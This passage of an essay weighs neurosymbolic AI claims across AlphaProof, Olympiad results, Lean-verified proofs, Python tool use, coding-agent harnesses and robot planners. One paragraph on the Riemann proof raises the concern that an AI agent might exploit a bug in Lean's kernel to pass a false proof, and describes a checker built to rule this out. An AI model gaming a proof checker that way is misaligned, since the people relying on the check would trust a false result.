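AlphaProof, DeepMind's other mathematics system of 2024, gets around this by using Lean, whose language can express almost any mathematics. A neural network proposes steps of a formal proof, Lean checks them, and the network learns from the results by reinforcement.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's paper on AlphaProof, describes two steps the team took to make the test fair. They froze the system before the problems came out, and they had two independent judges, the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, mark the solutions by the contest's rules.

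However, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. The geometry problem went to AlphaGeometry 2 because Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics built by Lean users, lacked some of the concepts such problems need. Marcus was otherwise delighted with the result, but he raised the translation as a reservation in his 2024 newsletter. He was right to, because people supplied the mathematical understanding needed to turn the English into exact formal statements.

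### The 2025 Olympiad in ordinary language

In April 2025, Davis and Marcus warned in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* that language models' scores on mathematics benchmarks were unreliable, because the problems may have been in the training data. The Olympiad that July was a cleaner test because its problems were new. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tried an experimental language model on them. Both models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) noted.

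OpenAI said its model worked under the students' time limits, two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English. Google said its model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, also worked in natural language from the official problem to the finished proof, within the time limit. This description rules out Lean and human translators, but Google was less explicit than OpenAI about whether its model could run code. One of the five problems was about two intersecting circles. A year earlier, DeepMind had needed AlphaGeometry 2 for a geometry problem.

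This is close to the experiment that a defender of LeCun would want. Engineers took away the symbolic engine, and a network did the same kind of work at a higher level. It remains unknown how the networks learned to do this. A proof checker or other symbolic program may have marked their practice answers, in which case a symbolic component helped train the networks even though they ran without it once finished. Marcus's newsletter *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* called the results impressive but complained that neither company had given much detail.

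Other critics questioned how much the medals meant. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* pointed out that such models often write several solutions and submit the best, as if a group of students had pooled their work. Epoch AI thought the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system. Both points affect how impressive the scores were, but say little about whether a model needs a symbolic engine to write a proof.

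### From contests to open problems

Within a year, language models were solving problems that no mathematician had solved. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a public OpenAI model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem in graph theory. A user had told the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem, but it finished in one, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. The same month, Anthropic's model Fable disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture without human help.

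On 6 October OpenAI published a batch of results from an unreleased model. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372 papers, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported 706 significant results. One result was a method for computing Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. The method is very slightly faster in principle than the standard one. Aaronson, a computer scientist, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expected some uses to follow once people understood the ideas. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarised Quanta Magazine's reporting that most of the results came from a single prompt.

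Marcus responded the next day in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), which also included remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao. He objected mainly to how little OpenAI had disclosed. He wanted to know the model's architecture, training and failure rate, and whether it had written each proof in one go, with Lean verifying it afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean. He wrote that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where a machine can check the answers.

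His question about Lean matters a great deal for the dispute with LeCun, because Lean can do three quite different jobs:

- **Finding a proof.** The model tries a step, reads Lean's verdict and tries again. AlphaProof works this way, and it is a hybrid in the full sense, because the search depends on the symbolic part.
- **Training a model.** Lean marks the model's practice proofs. The finished model may then work without Lean, as LeCun would hope.
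- **Checking a finished proof.** Lean confirms a proof that already exists. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic used Claude to put Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026). Wiles had found the proof three decades earlier without Lean.

OpenAI released Lean versions of some October results, so checking took place. Marcus's complaint about the other two jobs was fair.

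### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which control how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper.

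The checking is unusually well documented. Lean accepts a proof only after a small trusted program, the kernel, has checked every step. By 2026 some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has never seen an agent attempt this unasked, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was one of several checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one. Volunteers also compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's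 statement of the hypothesis to make sure he had proved the right statement. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Much less is known about Lean's part in the discovery. Alpöge has described months of looking for ideas with Claude. He steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge presents the Lean version as something he and Claude produced in addition to the argument, which suggests that the main ideas came first. It is unclear how often Claude relied on Lean's checks along the way.

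| Result | Lean used to find the proof | Lean used in training | Lean used to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI and Google, 2025 Olympiad | No | Not disclosed | No, people graded it |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, for some results |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Unclear | Not disclosed | Yes |

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance and to Lean and Mathlib, on which he said the solution "depended heavily". He is clearly right about checking the proof, since nobody would have trusted one this long without Lean, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether discovering it also depended heavily on these tools.

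He also criticized the proof for its length, repeating Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages. Alpöge then admitted that the number was a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives 60,000 pages instead. By 25 November there was a version with only 76,000 lines of Lean, so the original length was due more to haste than to the argument itself.

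Marcus's point about human guidance is stronger. Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis by itself, and Marcus doubts that any current AI could have. But the Jacobian conjecture was settled without such guidance, and most of the problems in OpenAI's October release apparently were too.

Marcus compared the proof to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a special-purpose feat that led to little else. The comparison suits Lean and Mathlib better than Claude, a general language model that people also use for writing and programming. Marcus is more convincing when he says that formal checking is hard to achieve outside mathematics, since medicine, for example, has no equivalent of Mathlib. Williams likewise thinks AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

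Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same observation. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argues that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. LeCun's position already allows for success in mathematics, where a system can check its own work. His doubts concern the physical world, where no tool like Lean can check a prediction about the next few seconds before they happen.

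## Language models that run code

Lean handles only mathematics, but a language model can also call a Python interpreter to run any calculation that can be written as a program. Marcus counts this as neurosymbolic AI. It is the most widely used of his examples, and the one for which critics most often accuse him of defining the term too broadly.

### What happens in a tool call

Suppose a user asks for 4,738 × 6,291. A model working alone predicts the digits of the answer one piece at a time and may get some wrong. With a Python tool, the calculation goes like this:

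1. The harness sends the model the question and a description of the tools it can use.
2. The model writes a request to run the code `print(4738 * 6291)`. At this point the request is only text.
3. The harness recognises the request and passes the code to the Python interpreter, which computes 29806758 by the fixed rules of arithmetic.
4. The harness adds that result to the conversation, again as text, and calls the model a second time.
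5. The model reads the longer conversation and writes its answer. Since it requests no further tool, the harness stops.

A coding agent, which edits and tests software for its user, repeats this cycle many times. The program that runs this loop can be very short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) gives an 18-line example that includes a limit on the number of cycles.

Python easily passes the first test of a hybrid, because it applies explicit rules to symbols. It also does much better than Kociemba's algorithm or AlphaGeometry's engine on the third test, because it is a general-purpose language and the model writes a new program for each problem. But Python guarantees only that the program will run correctly. If the model had typed a plus sign by mistake, Python would have returned 11029 just as reliably.

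### The argument from tools

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), Marcus argued that computer code is symbolic because a line such as *y* = 3*x* + 2 works for any value of *x*, even one that no one has tried before. OpenAI had let its models call Python since 2023. If models do better with such tools than without them, he argued, the gain comes from combining neural networks with symbols. He quoted François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning puzzles, as saying that a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic.

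Marcus's main evidence was a chart from the launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, showing scores on a hard benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. As he read it, the scores without tools were levelling off as xAI added computing power, while tools raised them dramatically. Comparing one model with and without tools is a proper ablation, but Marcus describes the additions as "python and other tools", and a search engine can raise an exam score by finding facts, without any reasoning by rules.

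The Tower of Hanoi isolates the role of code better. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 and eight need 255. A few lines of Python can solve the puzzle for any number of discs. The program moves the top *n* − 1 discs out of the way, moves the largest disc, then puts the others back on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack.

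In 2025 researchers at Apple made language models write out the moves without running code. Marcus reported in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc one. Occasional slips can't explain that drop, because a model that got each move right 99.8% of the time would finish seven discs about 78% of the time and eight discs about 60% of the time. The models still failed to carry out the solution procedure when the Apple team gave it to them.

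Marcus acknowledged the best reply to the study, that many people also fail with eight discs. He answered that people invented computers for this reason, and that AGI should be as reliable as computers. Another widely shared reply, "The illusion of the illusion", turned out to be an error-ridden joke written with AI. A research group got much better results by letting models such as o3 write code for the puzzle. So the models of 2025 could often state a procedure that they couldn't follow for hundreds of steps, and Python made up for that weakness. This supports Marcus's view that symbolic tools are valuable, and it also means that the network had learned enough about the symbols to write the program.

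### Whether Marcus has changed his claim

If calling Python is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, it is hard to say which systems don't qualify. A website that checks a password before letting someone use a chatbot also combines explicit rules with a neural network. It is reasonable to count only systems in which the symbolic part does some of the task itself. This would include a language model that uses Python to multiply two numbers, but not the website with the password check.

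Another objection is that the network still controls the process, because it determines what to compute and when. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". In a tool call, however, the model writes the code itself, and engineers supply the interpreter. Marcus says that companies are building this capacity in rather than having the network learn it. That is true of the interpreter, but the network does learn how to use it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes an early system, Toolformer, that learned from examples when to call outside software. This fits Browning and LeCun's view that a network can learn to use symbols.

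Critics also accuse Marcus of retreating from "language models are the wrong approach" to "language models need tools". In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user wrote that Marcus's essay "looks like a surrender" and that, by this standard, the big AI companies had been winning for his side since 2022.

Marcus replies with the passage from his 2018 paper that calls deep learning "one tool among many" and "a power screwdriver in a world in which we also need hammers". His reply answers the charge for hybrids in general, but by LeCun's rule, most of the credit goes to the people who got one working.

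His more specific doubts have held up less well. In the 2025 essay he wrote that code agents "inevitably fall apart" on complex tasks that require reasoning, but nine months later he called a code agent the biggest advance since the language model. He also suggested in 2025 that leaving language models at the core of future systems "may be a mistake", but the agent he praised has a language model at its core.

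### What the leaked file does

The agent was Claude Code. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic exposed the program's source code by accidentally including a debugging file in a routine update, as Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The leak did not include the weights of the language model, Claude.

In his April essay, Marcus said the leak proved that Claude Code was neurosymbolic. He wrote that the 3,167-line "kernel" at its centre, print.ts, was largely one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points, which the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised at once. He concluded that Claude Code was better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

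The same numbers appear in TechTrenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, which treats them as evidence of careless engineering. TechTrenches drew on a Hacker News comment by mohsen1, who called the code "the single worst function in the codebase" and thought Anthropic should split it into at least eight modules. A function with 486 branch points, or places where the program can go one way or another, is very hard to test. Marcus himself called the symbolic code "a mess" in a footnote.

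The comment also lists what the function handles: interruptions from the user, limits on how often the program can call the model, logins to Amazon's cloud service, the loading of plug-ins and switches from one model to another. The function's name, runHeadlessStreaming, indicates that it is for "headless" use, with no interactive screen. According to Anthropic's documentation, the `--print` option runs Claude Code this way so that other programs can call it.

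Most of those branches handle housekeeping, such as renewing an expired login. This work is necessary, but it does not help Claude find the bug in a user's program.

*Claude Code Exposed* (2026) identifies the core of Claude Code as query.ts, not print.ts. query.ts is a 1,729-line loop that sends the conversation to Claude, runs the tools Claude requests and returns the results. According to *query loop*, a guide to the code, every user message, interactive or not, passes through it. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes a simple loop surrounded by systems for safety, memory and extensions.

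Marcus therefore picked the wrong file, but part of his argument still holds, because query.ts is also an ordinary program that follows explicit rules. Claude Code is a hybrid under the first test, particularly when it runs code and returns the results to the model. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* cites a study that classed 98.4% of Claude Code's source as harness and 1.6% as AI decision logic. This is weaker support for Marcus than it may seem, because the figure measures the amount of code, not how much each part contributes. Claude's abilities lie in its weights, which aren't part of the source code.

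### Model or harness

Engineers would have to change the model and the harness separately to find out why Claude Code works well. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines and gives the model a single tool, the command line. By spring 2026, four of the eleven had published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software.

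| Harness | Approximate size | Score |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 100 lines (core) | over 74% |
| OpenHands | 80,000 to 110,000 lines | 77.6% |
| Claude Code | over 500,000 lines | 72.7% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 1.1 million lines | 69.1% |

The developers used different models at different times, so these scores don't show which harnesses are better. But they make it unlikely that success depends on an elaborate symbolic program. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the extra code in the larger systems deals with safety, user experience and connections to other software. If 100 lines of code and a command line are enough to score above 74%, the model must be doing most of the work of locating the fault and writing the repair.

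Marcus's reaction also suggests that the model matters. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he singled out "version 4.6" of Claude Code as impressive. But 4.6 was the version number of the neural network, Claude Opus, while the harness had its own version numbers, such as 2.1.206. His example is informal, and the harness was changing too.

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that the harness, the system surrounding the model, often plays as large a role as the model itself, which helps explain why a model can seem more capable in Claude Code than in a plain chat window. Barbaste and colleagues describe a more systematic experiment, Agentic Harness Engineering, in which a program automatically improved a harness that began with only a command line. The resulting system scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and the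 improved harness also worked with other families of models. In an ablation, the improvement came from the tools, the long-term memory and the software between the model and its tools, and changing only the model's written instructions did not produce it.

Another finding from the eleven harnesses favours Marcus, because engineers chose a symbolic method when a neural one was available. The harnesses search code with exact methods, such as matching text or analysing a program's grammar. None of them searches with embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent meaning.

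This makes Marcus's explanation too simple. Claude Code needs its loop and its tools, but mini-SWE-agent has those too, so they can't be what sets Claude Code apart. Scaling doesn't necessarily explain the rest, because developers can also improve a model through better training data or reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding code that passes its tests. In that case a symbolic program helps train the network, much as Lean can. Marcus noted in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had acknowledged using symbolic rules to generate training data, while most of its competitors disclosed very little.

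### A robot that plans with symbols

Claude Code is a language model to which engineers added tools. Other researchers have built in the symbolic part from the start and compared the resulting system directly with a neural network. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Price Is Not Right*, using a simulated robot arm that played Tower of Hanoi with blocks.

Its neural competitor was π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Duggan and colleagues trained π0 further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. They made two versions, one that had to work out the whole game itself and one that received correct step-by-step instructions from an outside planner.

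In the hybrid, a neural network finds the blocks in the images, and a symbolic planner searches for a legal series of moves. Small neural networks control the arm during each move. A logic program inferred the rules of the game from 50 stacking demonstrations whose steps people had labelled. The hybrid's training included no complete games.

On three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the better VLA succeeded 34% of the time. On four blocks, which the hybrid had not trained on, it succeeded 78% of the time and both VLAs failed every attempt. The hybrid took 34 minutes to train, compared with more than a day and a half for the VLA, and used 1% of the energy, according to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*. While playing, it used about 5% as much energy as the VLA, AlgeriaTech reported.

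Marcus presented this as further evidence for hybrids, and the four-block result does show the benefit of an explicit rule. A planner that knows the rules can apply them to a taller stack without new training. But the planner can't account for the whole difference, because one of the VLAs received correct plans and still did badly. That VLA was also a hybrid in Marcus's sense. Much of its trouble must have come from carrying out the moves, and the successful system located blocks and controlled the arm differently.

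The energy comparison also needs care because π0 is a large general model that other teams can adapt to other jobs, while the hybrid learned only to stack blocks. Marcus made the same point, calling the hybrid "purpose-built" and saying he would prefer a general system that could work out what each occasion requires. The puzzle also suits a symbolic planner unusually well because it has a few exact rules that never change.

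*SkipVLA* (2026) comes closer to isolating what planning adds, because it tested the same two VLAs on real robots with and without a classical planner that takes over some of the steps. In three tasks that involved picking up and putting down objects, with 20 trials of each, the planner improved both models on every measure. It cut the energy per successful trial by an average of 29% for one model and 52% for the other. These savings are much smaller than those in the Hanoi experiment.

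### AlexNot and the ARC puzzles

Nicky Case and Nora Danger removed the neural network altogether in AlexNot, a purely symbolic program they describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). AlexNot is a program for ARC-AGI-2, the second set of Chollet's puzzles. Each puzzle gives two to six pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so programmers can't write all the rules in advance.

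AlexNot looks for a short program that reproduces the examples. It makes random changes to its candidate programs, keeps the better ones and repeats. A good candidate must be accurate and simple, because a program that merely lists the right answers would not solve the next grid. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search towards familiar ideas such as movement and counting.

AlexNot alone scored 13.33% on the public puzzles and cost $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, a neural system. NVARC had won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on a private set of puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

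This gain indicates that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses. It is weaker evidence that the gain came from using symbols, since any two solvers with different weaknesses can do better together than either does alone. Combining NVARC with a second neural system of similar strength would help test this. The scores may also come from different sets of puzzles, so the 7.5-point difference is only a rough measure of what AlexNot added.

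Case and Danger call AlexNot a proof of concept and do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. They adapted it to recover equations from measurements in physics, biology and business, which suggests that the method can work on more than coloured grids. But people still chose the building blocks for each version, a limitation AlphaGeometry shares.

Language models that write their own programs avoid some of that work. ARC-AGI-3, the next set of puzzles, consists of small video games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to The Duck, a system from Tufa Labs in which a small language model plays by writing and running Python.
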